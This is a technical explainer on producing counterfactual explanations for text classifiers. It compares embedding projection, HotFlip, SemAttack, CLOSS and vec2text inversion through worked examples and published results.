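A similarity penalty doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual will stay close to the original or flip the label. The search may return a complete rewrite or the unchanged original, and users can't tell which from a low total loss, so they have to run the classifier on the result and measure its distance separately. A hard limit guarantees closeness by whatever measure it uses, because the method discards every text beyond the limit. The result may still fail to flip the label, and if the method also discards texts that fail, it may return nothing.

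If a search is exhaustive, finding nothing proves that no counterfactual exists within the distance limit. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates a classifier and a distance limit into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within the limit. The method halves the range of possible distances after each check to narrow down the smallest distance at which a counterfactual exists. With distances scaled from 0 to 1, seven checks locate it to within 0.01. Searches over ordinary prose cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, so when they find nothing, a close counterfactual may still exist.

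The main reason to keep a penalty alongside a hard limit is that the limit doesn't guide the search toward smaller edits. Qin and colleagues treat a hard constraint as a very large penalty that applies only when a text breaks the rule. Within the limit it is flat and has no gradient, so a one-word edit and a five-word edit score the same. The effect of a limit also depends on the length of the text. A cap of 15 percent of tokens allows eight changes in a 57-token review and none in "the film was good".

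A hard limit is better when distant counterfactuals are useless, for instance because a reader has to take in every change at a glance, and when some texts can go without an explanation. If the classifier takes little compute to run, the limit can also replace λ. The method then tries all the one-word edits it can generate, followed by two-word edits, and stops at the first text that flips the label. For the second classifier above, this search finds "the film was truly bad", which no value of λ could find.

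## What does restricting nearest-neighbour projection do?

A search over embeddings has to end in real words, so projection replaces each altered embedding with the nearest token from a list. Restricting that list, or the directions in which the embeddings may move, changes which texts the search can reach. Most of these restrictions come from research on adversarial examples, where the goal is to change a model's output without changing the text's meaning. Counterfactuals often require a change in meaning, so a restriction that is useful for adversarial examples can make a counterfactual impossible to find.

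### The procedure

The basic loop has five steps:

1. Look up the embedding of each token in the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective and move the embeddings a small step in the direction that lowers it.
3. At each position, find the allowed token whose embedding is nearest to the altered one.
4. Put these tokens into the text and run the classifier on it.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

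If $e'$ is the altered embedding, $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$, and $S$ the candidate set, projection by Euclidean distance picks

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v \in S} \lVert e_v - e' \rVert_2$$

and projection by cosine similarity picks

$$v^* = \arg\max_{v \in S} \frac{e_v^{\top} e'}{\lVert e_v \rVert \, \lVert e' \rVert}.$$

Without any restriction, $S$ is the whole vocabulary.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of several hundred. "Good" is at (2, 2), "fine" at (1.5, 2.2), "bad" at (0, 1), and a rare token, perhaps a fragment of a surname, at (1, 1.4). The classifier labels "the film was ..." negative when twice the first number plus the second is below 3. Only "bad" meets that condition. The search moves the embedding of "good" roughly along the line toward "bad", and the table gives the nearest token by Euclidean distance at three points on the way.

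| Altered embedding | Any token allowed | Rare token barred | Only "good" and its synonym "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 1.9) | good | good | good |
| (1.2, 1.6) | rare token | fine | fine |
| (0.6, 1.2) | rare token | bad | fine |

The point (1.8, 1.9) is only 0.22 from "good", so it projects back to "good" and the text doesn't change. The point (1.2, 1.6) is 0.28 from the rare token and 0.67 from "fine", both still positive. At (0.6, 1.2), the classifier already labels the altered embedding negative, but the nearest token is the rare one, 0.45 away, and projecting to it makes the label positive again. If the rare token is barred, the point projects to "bad", 0.63 away, and the label stays negative. With a synonym list, the same point projects to "fine", and moving farther along the line doesn't help because "bad" isn't on the list.

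The result also depends on the distance measure. By cosine similarity, (0.6, 1.2) is closest to "fine" (0.991), followed by the rare token (0.988) and "good" (0.949), with "bad" last (0.894). Cosine compares only directions, and this point lies in nearly the same direction as "fine" but much closer to the origin. A search that projects by cosine would therefore not select "bad" here, even with the rare token barred.

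### Snapping back

Snapping back happens in real models. In *EmbedGrad*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the embeddings of written instructions such as "please reason step by step" and trained them on labelled problems without changing the language model. One small model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 14.74 to 58.96 percent. Yet for every token of the optimised prompts they examined, the most similar token in the vocabulary was still the original one, so projection would restore the old prompt and the old accuracy. Hou and colleagues count this closeness to the original tokens as an advantage, since the prompt keeps its meaning. For explanation it is a disadvantage, because the nearest words stay the same even though the model's behaviour changed a great deal.

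If every step starts from the projected token, a search with small steps can keep returning to that token forever. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, avoid this by listing the texts their search has already produced. When projection gives a new text, the next step starts from its tokens. When it gives a text on the list, the next step starts from the altered embeddings, so small movements add up. In the example, with steps of (−0.2, −0.1) and Euclidean distance, the first two steps both end at (1.8, 1.9) and give "good". The third continues from there to (1.6, 1.8), where "fine" is nearest.

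A method called PEZ goes further and never resets the embedding. It projects to the nearest token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to a continuous vector that it keeps in the background:

$$e' \leftarrow e' - \alpha \, \nabla L(\text{Proj}(e'))$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The gradient always comes from a real text, but the background vector can still drift until a different token is nearest. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PEZ on yes-or-no reading questions with a small language model. Its best accuracy was 38 percent, the same as with no prompt. A soft prompt, which is a short run of trained vectors placed before the input, reached 62 percent. This is weaker evidence against PEZ than it seems, because about 62 percent of the answers in that dataset are "yes". A model would therefore score about 62 percent by always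 answering "yes" and about 38 percent by always answering "no".

### Why the nearest token can mislead

Patel and colleagues also report that projecting soft prompts to their nearest tokens produces gibberish and loses all of the improvement. They suggest that this happens because tokens are so sparse in the embedding space that the nearest one is usually far away, and because a model trained only on real tokens' embeddings may behave erratically between them. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites earlier work with similar findings, including Khashabi and colleagues' 2022 finding that the projected text sometimes contradicts the task that the soft prompt performs. The paper proposes training a separate model to translate soft prompts into words.

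Projection does not always destroy what the optimiser found, though it is hard to predict when it will. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for a model that finds objects in images. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token kept most of the gain.

Unlike soft prompts, which usually start from random vectors, a counterfactual search starts from real words and often has a penalty pulling it back to them. This is closer to the set-up of Hou and colleagues, which suggests that a counterfactual search is more likely to fail by snapping back to the original words than by producing gibberish. This is only an analogy, because none of these studies searched for counterfactuals.

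A further problem is that points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions can all be about equally far apart. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25 and none were below 20. A little noise can then change which point is nearest, and a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes a hub, meaning the nearest neighbour of many others, without being close to any of them. Nielsen and colleagues examined five language models and generally found hubs when they compared the models' internal vectors by Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity does not avoid the problem, because it ranks neighbours exactly as Euclidean distance does once every vector has been scaled to the same length.

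The rare token in the example behaves like a hub because it is the nearest neighbour of two of the three points. Barring rare tokens helps if the hubs are rare, but a common word can also be a hub. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs before making such comparisons, and a method could do this at the projection step.

### Choosing tokens without an altered embedding

HotFlip avoids projection altogether. For each possible replacement, it uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change:

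$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_i)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} L$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token. If the loss in the example is the classifier's score, twice the first number plus the second, then replacing "good" with "fine" lowers it by 0.8, with the rare token by 2.6, and with "bad" by 5. HotFlip would choose "bad" immediately and never snap back. McAleese and Keane describe HotFlip as collecting candidates for each position and combining them by beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each stage.

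The estimate is exact here only because the example's classifier is linear. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the same kind of estimate in a search for texts that strongly activate individual features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. The search sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over those ranks, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The gradient can therefore find some very good swaps, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular swap will work. Combining gradient-based swaps with tokens that the language model considered likely, and starting from a better initial text, beat gradient-based swaps alone on 70 percent of 486 features.

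They also tested whether penalising unnatural text made the results easier to understand, but three raters who compared texts for 60 features found no noticeable improvement. Patel and colleagues got a similar result with prompts for classifying film reviews. After they added a reward for low perplexity, one prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell from 81 to 71 percent. A fluency term in the objective seems a weak substitute for controlling which tokens the search may use.

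### Restricting the direction of movement

One way to make projection less arbitrary is to let an embedding move only toward real words in the first place. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, did this for adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from slightly altered inputs so that small changes affect it less. They computed the direction from the current word to each other word, scaled it to length one, and built every movement as a weighted sum:

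$$r = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \, \frac{e_k - e_i}{\lVert e_k - e_i \rVert_2}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ gives the strength of the movement toward word $k$, and the change is read as a move toward the word with the largest weight. Calculating directions between all pairs of words takes too much computation, so Sato and colleagues used only about ten nearest neighbours of each word, because they considered distant words nearly unrelated to it.

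A weighted sum can still point between several words, and because its weights can be negative, it can also point away from a word. Barham and Feizi (2019) raised this objection in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* and proposed a stricter method, SPGD. It first computes an unrestricted movement, then finds the near neighbour whose direction best matches that movement, and keeps only the part of the movement along that direction. It also cancels the smallest movements in each text, so most words stay where they are.

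The unrestricted move goes from "good" to (0.6, 1.2). If "fine" and "bad" are the allowed neighbours, this move points almost straight at "bad", and SPGD goes 1.61 of the 2.24 units toward it. If only "fine" is near enough to be allowed, SPGD moves in that direction instead and ends at about (1.07, 2.37), past "fine" and still well inside the positive region. With a direction rule, the reader can thus see which word a movement stands for, but that word must come from the list of neighbours. The movement may also stop short of the word, so a counterfactual method would have to substitute the word's token and run the classifier again.

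Barham and Feizi tested SPGD on film reviews averaging about 240 words. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.9 under a language model trained on the same reviews. Perplexity rose to 119.0 with SPGD, 122.5 with movements in any direction and 123.9 with the method of Sato and colleagues. Barham and Feizi suspect that Sato's method scored worse because it makes much larger movements and doesn't limit how many neighbours each one combines. They also say that cancelling small movements makes SPGD's texts more probable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction rule. The results show that SPGD's texts stay natural when small movements are used to train a more robust classifier, but the experiment didn't measure how often counterfactual explanations would flip a classifier's prediction.

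### Restricting the candidate set

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, leave the direction of movement free and restrict the tokens instead. After each gradient step, their method picks the token nearest to the altered embedding, but only from a set prepared for that word. They built three kinds of set, each of which preserves something different:

- Typos keep the word recognisable to a person.
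- Synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, keep the dictionary meaning. Wang and colleagues also kept only the most frequent part of speech, since "use" has different synonyms as a noun and as a verb.
- Neighbours in BERT's contextual embeddings keep the meaning a word has in its sentence. For "experienced" in "what I've experienced here", the set includes "encountered" and "saw". For "experienced sales rep", it includes "skilled" and "trained". A frequency filter removes neighbours that turn up only rarely.

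They tested each set on a BERT classifier that rates Yelp reviews from one to five stars. The target was the opposite end of the scale from the review's true rating.

| Candidate set | Reached the target label | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| WordNet synonyms | 69.3% | 13.9% |
| BERT neighbours | 79.7% | 11.1% |
| All three | 93.8% | 10.2% |
| Any word (HotFlip) | 24.0% | 44.9% |

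Combining the sets raised the success rate by 14 points over the best single set, with slightly fewer changes. Having more words to choose from made it easier to find one that worked, even though the combined sets averaged only about 12 words. HotFlip could choose from the entire vocabulary and did far worse, but it also searches differently, so its result doesn't show that a larger vocabulary hurts.

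TextFooler, an adversarial method from 2020, restricts candidates more simply. It is black-box and has no altered embedding to project, so it takes the words nearest to the original word. Antonyms often lie close together in ordinary word vectors, so TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted these in 2016 so that distance reflects synonymy better and antonyms are no longer near neighbours. *PivotAttack* (2026) still draws its candidates from the same vectors.

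For translation, Sadrizadeh and colleagues measure distance in a different embedding space. Their method takes gradient steps in the translation model's embedding space, uses a learned linear map to convert the result into GPT-2's embedding space, and finds the nearest token there by cosine similarity. They argue that a language model's embeddings capture what tokens mean, so the nearest token should be closer in meaning. The method can still choose any token, so it is less restrictive than a synonym list.

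The aim was to make a chosen word appear in the translation. With the French word for "war", the new method succeeded on 99 percent of sentences, and its edits had an average sentence similarity to the original of 0.83. Seq2Sick, an earlier method that measures distance in the translation model's own space, succeeded on 87 percent, with a similarity of 0.73. When the chosen word was already the second most likely one at some position, the gap in success rates narrowed to 76 against 69 percent, and Seq2Sick's edits were marginally more similar to the original (0.92 against 0.91). The new method also picks the best position for the word at every step, and its success rate dropped sharply when the position was fixed, so the language model's space doesn't explain all of its advantage. The method can also produce non-words, as when it changed "additional bureaucracy" to "additional workforc".

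### When the meaning has to change

Restricting replacements to synonyms can be a poor way to find counterfactuals. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, defines each word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. It then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every text made by replacing any of the words with synonyms. If each word had eight synonyms, for example, "the film was good" would have 9⁴ = 6,561 such texts, counting the original. If the proof succeeds, a counterfactual search restricted to those synonyms cannot find anything, so this kind of search explains less about classifiers that are more robust by this standard.

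Many classifiers fall short of that standard, so synonyms often flip their predictions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a one-star review says that a business needs to "hire experienced sales rep". Changing "experienced" to "skilled" moved the prediction to five stars. People who read a sample of the altered Yelp reviews and chose between the true label and the target label were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for unaltered reviews. The edits had therefore changed the classifier's prediction without changing the sentiment. They usefully expose a flaw in the classifier, much like a label that depends on "film" rather than "movie", but they don't show which change of opinion would have produced a different rating.

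McAleese and Keane add that a counterfactual explanation needs changes that people notice and understand. They think adversarial methods can still be reused for counterfactuals, but only if the part that preserves meaning is removed.

Researchers who study adversarial examples often treat the edits that are most useful in a counterfactual as mistakes. Wang and colleagues criticise BERT-Attack, which considers 48 candidates per word, because it sometimes replaces a word with its antonym. Barham and Feizi worry that an edit may change a review from positive to negative, which would make its old label wrong for training. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad" both substitutes an antonym and makes the review negative.

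Antonyms are often near neighbours in ordinary embeddings, so a list of the ten nearest neighbours of "good" might well include "bad". The worked example overstates the difficulty of reaching "bad" by placing it farther from "good" than any other token. Counter-fitted vectors probably would keep "bad" off the list, since they are designed to separate antonyms. A designer who copies TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors into a counterfactual method because they are "better" at meaning may therefore remove the words that the search needs.

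### Removing the constraints

Pope and Fern ran the most directly relevant experiment. They tested several adversarial methods with and without the constraints that protect meaning, so that they could compare them fairly with their own method, CLOSS. Most of the methods required a minimum similarity between the sentence embeddings of the old and new texts. Other constraints prevented changes to stop words (very common words such as "the") and required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. All methods could change at most 15 percent of tokens.

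The table gives the results for RoBERTa on short film reviews. BAE takes its candidates from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, while PWWS uses WordNet synonyms. In each cell, the figure with constraints comes before the figure without them.

| Method | Failed to flip | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 69.4% → 16.6% | 4.6% → 5.7% | 110 → 107 |
| TextFooler | 22.3% → 12.7% | 6.3% → 5.7% | 91.5 → 93.9 |
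| PWWS | 14.6% → 12.1% | 5.9% → 5.9% | 96 → 102 |

BAE gained by far the most. BERT's predictions for the last word of "the film was good" can include "bad" as easily as "great", so the constraints had many useful candidates to remove. TextFooler and PWWS gained less, and Pope and Fern point out that both were still limited to synonyms. Failures fell and BAE improved the most in all their other tests, which covered BERT as well as RoBERTa and added a task about whether a passage answers a question.

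However, TextFooler failed less often than BAE even after the constraints were removed from both, although TextFooler could use only synonyms. A synonym list therefore doesn't prevent flips in general. These reviews are long enough to allow several edits under the cap, and a few slightly weaker synonyms may together change the classifier's prediction. The four-word running example makes flipping a label with synonyms look harder than it is on longer texts. The list does rule out flipping the label directly with an antonym.

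Without the constraints, TextFooler changed fewer tokens in all four tests, even though it now succeeded on texts where it had previously failed. The constraints had probably blocked an effective replacement and forced the search to make several weaker ones. BAE changed more tokens without the constraints in all four tests. If closeness means the share of words that stay the same, protecting the meaning of a text can therefore move a counterfactual either closer to the original or further from it.

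Perplexity rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons when constraints were removed, by between 2 and 13 percent, and fell slightly, from 110 to 107, for BAE on RoBERTa's film reviews. Pope and Fern read the general rise as a loss of quality, which is plausible because a part-of-speech rule prevents some ungrammatical replacements. But these averages also leave out the failures, and BAE's success rate on these reviews went from 31 to 83 percent. Its two perplexity figures therefore come from largely different sets of reviews, so the drop isn't evidence that removing constraints made the writing more natural. The rises elsewhere could also partly reflect harder texts.

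Because Pope and Fern removed all the constraints together, we can't tell from their results which one blocked the most flips. A part-of-speech rule looks fairly harmless for counterfactuals, since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. A rule against changing stop words could block useful edits, because many stop-word lists include "not", and changing "not" to "very" in "the film was not good" reverses the review. The effect of a minimum sentence similarity is harder to predict, because sentence encoders often rate opposites as nearly identical. A sensible starting point would be to bar word fragments, keep the part-of-speech rule and allow antonyms, though this would still allow implausible edits such as "the film was purple".

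## Can a language model choose the replacement words instead?

Nearest-neighbour projection ignores the surrounding words, so it can replace "good" in "the film was good" with a fragment of a surname. A masked language model such as BERT uses the whole sentence to score every token in its vocabulary at each position. After "the film was", adjectives score much higher than surnames. CLOSS (Pope and Fern, 2021) uses such a model to turn altered embeddings into candidate words.

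### How CLOSS collects candidates

CLOSS starts by optimising the embeddings of the original text:

$$\min_{E'} \; \mathrm{CE}(f(E'), y') + \sum_{j} \lVert e'_j - e_j \rVert_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target label's probability. The second is an L1 penalty with a weight of 1. The optimiser takes 30 steps, and CLOSS keeps the altered embeddings from every step, which makes the result less sensitive to when the optimisation stops.

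CLOSS then passes each of these 30 versions through the classifier's encoder, the layers that process the embeddings, and a language-model head, a final layer that turns the encoder's output into token logits. To turn BERT into a classifier, developers replace this head with one that outputs labels and train the encoder further on the new task. The old head then no longer matches the encoder, so Pope and Fern retrain it, which is quick because they use only the 1,000 texts they want to explain.

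If $T_k(v, t)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$ after step $k$, the candidate set grows by one token per step:

$$S_t^k = S_t^{k-1} \cup \Big\{ \arg\max_{v \notin S_t^{k-1} \cup \{x_t\}} T_k(v, t) \Big\}$$

In words, CLOSS adds the highest-scoring token that is neither the original nor already in the set. Here is an invented example for the last word of "the film was good":

| Step | Highest-scoring tokens, in order | New candidate |
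|---|---|---|
| 1 | good, great, fine | great |
| 2 | good, great, fine | fine |
| 3 | good, fine, bad | bad |

"Bad" becomes a candidate even though "good" still has the highest score. CLOSS excludes the original word, so it can't return to "good" as projection can. It uses the altered embeddings only to suggest words, and runs the classifier on real text in all later steps.

### Shapley values and the beam search

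Thirty candidates per position make 1,710 possible substitutions in a 57-token review. CLOSS first discards positions that have little influence on the classifier, using a saliency score:

$$\text{saliency}(i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} \hat{y} \odot e_i \rVert^2$$

This multiplies each number in the token's embedding by its gradient, then sums the squares of the products. CLOSS keeps only as many positions as it is allowed to change. With a cap of 15 percent, that leaves eight positions and 240 substitutions.

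Next, it estimates how useful each substitution is in combination with others. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, measures how much a player adds to a team. Here the players are substitutions, and a team $L$ is a set of substitutions made at the same time. Its value $V(L)$ is how far it moves the classifier's output toward the target label. CLOSS fixes the team size at half the cap, so about four substitutions in this review, and calculates

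$$SV(s) = \underset{L \ni s}{\text{mean}}\; V(L) - \underset{L \not\ni s}{\text{mean}}\; V(L)$$

where the first mean covers the teams that include substitution $s$ and the second covers the teams that don't.

Suppose the text is "the film was good and never dull", and each team contains two of three possible substitutions. Changing "good" to "bad" and "never" to "often" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.8. Changing "good" to "bad" and "film" to "movie" lowers it by 0.5, and changing "never" to "often" and "film" to "movie" lowers it by 0.3. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average drop for the two teams that include it, 0.65, minus the drop for the team that doesn't, 0.3, which is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "often" and −0.4 for "movie".

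There are too many combinations of substitutions to test them all, so CLOSS tests a sample. Each test gives information about every substitution in the combination, so 300 tests are enough to cover each substitution about five times, whatever the length of the text.

Finally, a beam search builds the counterfactual, starting from the unchanged text. At each step, it extends each partial solution in 15 ways, each adding one substitution, with preference given to substitutions with high Shapley values. It ranks the results by the target label's probability minus the share of tokens changed and keeps the best 15. The search stops at the first text that flips the label, or when it reaches the cap.

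The subtraction in the ranking probably does very little as a similarity penalty. Every text at a given stage of a breadth-first search has the same number of changes, so subtracting the share of words changed doesn't alter the order. The search keeps the text close to the original by trying fewer changes first.

### HotFlip, the main comparison

HotFlip also uses beam search, but it estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary from the gradient, without a language model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed it to change single characters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a news story from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Their search recomputes the gradient after each change and adds up the estimates:

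$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \frac{\partial L(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial L(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial L(x_2)}{\partial c_3}$$

$L$ is the classifier's loss on its current label, $x_0$ is the original, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the texts after one and two changes. One gradient calculation scores every possible next change. Calculating their effects exactly would take about 1.7 million classifier runs for a 57-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000.

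Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words in film reviews, with rules to preserve the meaning. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8, and stop words could not be replaced. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2 percent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

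Pope and Fern dropped these rules and adapted HotFlip to tokens. With its original search settings, it failed on 37 percent of short film reviews when explaining RoBERTa's predictions. They then widened the beam from 10 to 100 and required each extension of the same text to change a different position. Failures fell to 7.1 percent, so the original search settings had caused many of the earlier failures.

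### What each part of CLOSS contributes

The table compares CLOSS with this tuned HotFlip, BERT-Attack, and three reduced versions of CLOSS. BERT-Attack picks replacements from BERT's predictions for the original text, and the version here has no constraints on meaning. All results are for RoBERTa on short film reviews, with a cap of 15 percent.

| Method | Failed to flip | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
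|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72 |
| CLOSS without embedding optimisation | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63 |
| CLOSS with the old language-model head | 5.5% | 3.2% | 74 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 85 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |
| BERT-Attack, unconstrained | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78 |

The language model accounts for most of the improvement in fluency. Without Shapley values, CLOSS fails more often than HotFlip and changes more tokens, but its perplexity is still lower, at 85 against 122. Eight evaluators also ranked counterfactuals of 100 reviews by grammar. CLOSS ranked best, with an average rank of 1.54, against 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. All three methods had succeeded on each of these reviews, so differences in which texts they failed on can't explain the ranking.

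A shortlist of 30 words per position can also leave out the word that would have flipped the label. On the task of judging whether a passage answers a question, the tuned HotFlip failed on 3.4 percent of texts for RoBERTa and 2.1 percent for BERT, while CLOSS failed on 5.1 percent and 3.5 percent.

Closeness depends mainly on the Shapley values. Without them, the share of changed tokens rises from 3.1 to 5.7 percent, because the search makes substitutions that don't help. Removing the optimisation, and with it the L1 penalty, leaves the share almost unchanged, though the penalty may still help to keep the altered embeddings realistic.

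Computing Shapley values takes many classifier queries. CLOSS averages 558 per review, against 305 for the tuned HotFlip. Pope and Fern tested whether a wider beam could replace Shapley values, but on short reviews the version without them still failed more often, even when it used more queries.

### The price of unnatural embeddings

Optimising the embeddings reduces the failure rate from 7.3 to 4.2 percent but raises perplexity from 63 to 72. In all four combinations of classifier and task, optimisation prevents two to four failures per hundred texts and raises perplexity by 4 to 28 percent. Pope and Fern suggest that the optimiser can produce embeddings unlike those of any text the language model was trained on, which makes the model's word predictions less reliable.

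This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the version without optimisation also uses the original language model, with its own encoder and head. The version with the old head still optimises the embeddings, but it does only slightly better than the version without optimisation on three of the four tests. On the fourth, question answering with RoBERTa, it fails slightly more often (7.9 against 7.2 percent). Optimisation therefore seems to help much more when the head has been retrained to interpret the classifier's encoder.

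A language model doesn't guarantee real words either. In one review, CLOSS changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series". CLOSS can't delete words, so it may have garbled the phrase to remove its effect.

McAleese and Keane used the version of CLOSS without optimisation in their 2024 comparison. With a cap of 30 percent, it flipped 99 percent of labels on the question-answering task, against 88 percent for HotFlip, and its edits were closer and more fluent. They attribute the high validity of such methods to their access to the classifier's gradients. However, this version needs the gradient only to choose positions, and it beat HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose every substitution. Another possible reason is that CLOSS tests hundreds of texts on the classifier, while the prompted language models in the comparison got no feedback from it. Newer methods such as *iFlip*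 (2026) give a prompted model the classifier's confidence in its last attempt.

### Changing the edit cap

Pope and Fern repeated their tests, capping the share of tokens a method could change at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 percent. Raising the cap lowered failure rates and raised perplexity, as one would expect when a method can keep editing a text until the classifier's prediction changes. For a given failure rate, CLOSS generally had the lowest perplexity, except with RoBERTa on the question-answering task, where BERT-Attack did about as well.

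The cap also affects how CLOSS scores substitutions. At 50 percent, a 57-token review has 28 editable positions, and each team contains about 14 substitutions. A word's Shapley value then measures how much it helps alongside about 13 other changes, which is probably a poor guide to whether it can flip the label alone. A low cap is therefore better for someone who wants edits of one or two words, even though the search stops at the first success.

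Increasing the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300 also reduced failures, from 4.2 to 0.4 percent on RoBERTa's film reviews, with the cap still at 15 percent. Almost all of these reviews therefore had a valid counterfactual within the cap, but the default shortlist missed some of them. The larger shortlist required ten times as many Shapley tests, about 3,000 per text. Adding options without adding tests can increase failures. When the researchers let CLOSS edit any position, failures rose to 6.2 percent, then fell to 0.5 percent once they increased the number of tests in proportion.

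### Turning a whole vector back into text

CLOSS only replaces tokens, so it can't produce "the film was not good". A different approach represents the whole text as one vector, alters that vector, and trains a model to write the text that the new vector stands for. The length and word order can then change freely. If $\text{enc}$ is the encoder and $g$ the alteration, the counterfactual is

$$x' = \text{enc}^{-1}\big(g(\text{enc}(x))\big)$$

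An encoder has no exact inverse, so $\text{enc}^{-1}$ is an approximation. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) used vec2text, a two-part method from 2023. An inverter makes a first guess at the text from the vector. A corrector then takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. Repeating the correction brings the guess's embedding closer to the target. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines inversion as finding a text approximately equal to the original. Small differences between the two texts that are harmless for most purposes matter a great deal in a counterfactual.

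Avitan and colleagues changed the gender encoded in short biographies. Their aim was to show what such an alteration does to a text, rather than to flip a particular classifier. They tested three alterations:

- LEACE removes the information that a linear classifier could use to predict gender.
- MiMiC shifts and rescales the vectors of one gender so that their mean and covariance match those of the other.
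- MiMiC+ does the same, then pushes the vector further along the line between the two averages.

As a one-dimensional example of MiMiC, suppose men's biographies average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and women's average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A man's biography at 3 is one standard deviation above the men's average, so MiMiC moves it to −0.5, one standard deviation above the women's average.

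MiMiC usually changed the gender as intended. People identified the subject as male in 82 percent of women's biographies after the change, up from 3 percent. For men's biographies, the share identified as female rose from 10 to 86 percent. LEACE was supposed to remove gender, but people judged the subject's gender unclear in only 8 percent of the altered women's biographies and male in 66 percent. Biographies in English are hard to write without "he" or "she", so the inverter probably had to use one.

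Keeping the rest of the biography the same was harder. In one example, a female painter who had studied at the Wimbledon School of Art became a man who had studied at the London College of Art, and the names of two teachers and the list of countries also changed. Changing only the gender would have required only replacing "she" with "he" in two places.

### Separating the intervention from the inverter

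The inverter may cause changes like these even when nobody has altered the vector. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, measured such errors for three encoders, including GTR-base, which Avitan and colleagues used. They embedded texts of 60 to 80 characters and reconstructed them with up to five corrections. For GTR-base, only 11 percent of the reconstructed general instructions and 9 percent of the Wikipedia passages matched the original word for word. Average BERTScores were high, at 92.5 and 87.4 out of 100, but BERTScore can miss a changed name or number.

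These figures don't apply directly to the biographies, because Avitan and colleagues trained their inverter on biographies and allowed 20 corrections. In the original vec2text paper, the best setting recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. But Avitan and colleagues also report that their inverter changes numbers and places, and these errors affect the content. A classifier that predicts people's professions was 86.4 percent accurate when trained on the original biographies and 81.5 percent when trained on reconstructions with no change of gender.

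A fair test therefore compares the counterfactual with a reconstruction of the unaltered vector. Suppose inverting the unaltered vector of "the film was good" gives "the movie was good", and inverting the altered one gives "the movie was bad". Only the change from "good" to "bad" is then due to the alteration. The same comparison also checks validity, because if the reconstruction alone flips the classifier's label, the flip can't be attributed to the alteration.

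Avitan and colleagues measured an average GPT-2 perplexity of 105 for the originals, 53 for plain reconstructions and between 49 and 53 for the counterfactuals, so nearly all of the drop came from inversion. They also compared how often each word appears in counterfactuals and in plain reconstructions, which cancels out the inverter's general bias toward certain words. After the change from female to male, "developer" and "managers" became more common and "classrooms" became less common. This suggests that the encoder links gender to occupation as well as to pronouns.

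Their human ratings lack this baseline, because raters compared counterfactuals only with the originals. The ratings are also less favourable to the counterfactuals than the paper's analysis suggests. For women's biographies altered by LEACE, raters found the original more readable in 55 of 100 comparisons, the counterfactual in 16, and neither in 29. The paper reports no significant preference for the original, but its test effectively counts ties against it. Excluding ties, raters preferred the original 77 percent of the time.

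Averages can't show which changes in a single biography came from the inverter. The inverter was trained on vectors of real texts, so it may make more mistakes on altered vectors. Subtracting its errors on unaltered vectors would then remove too little. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the inverter's changes from those caused by altering the vector.

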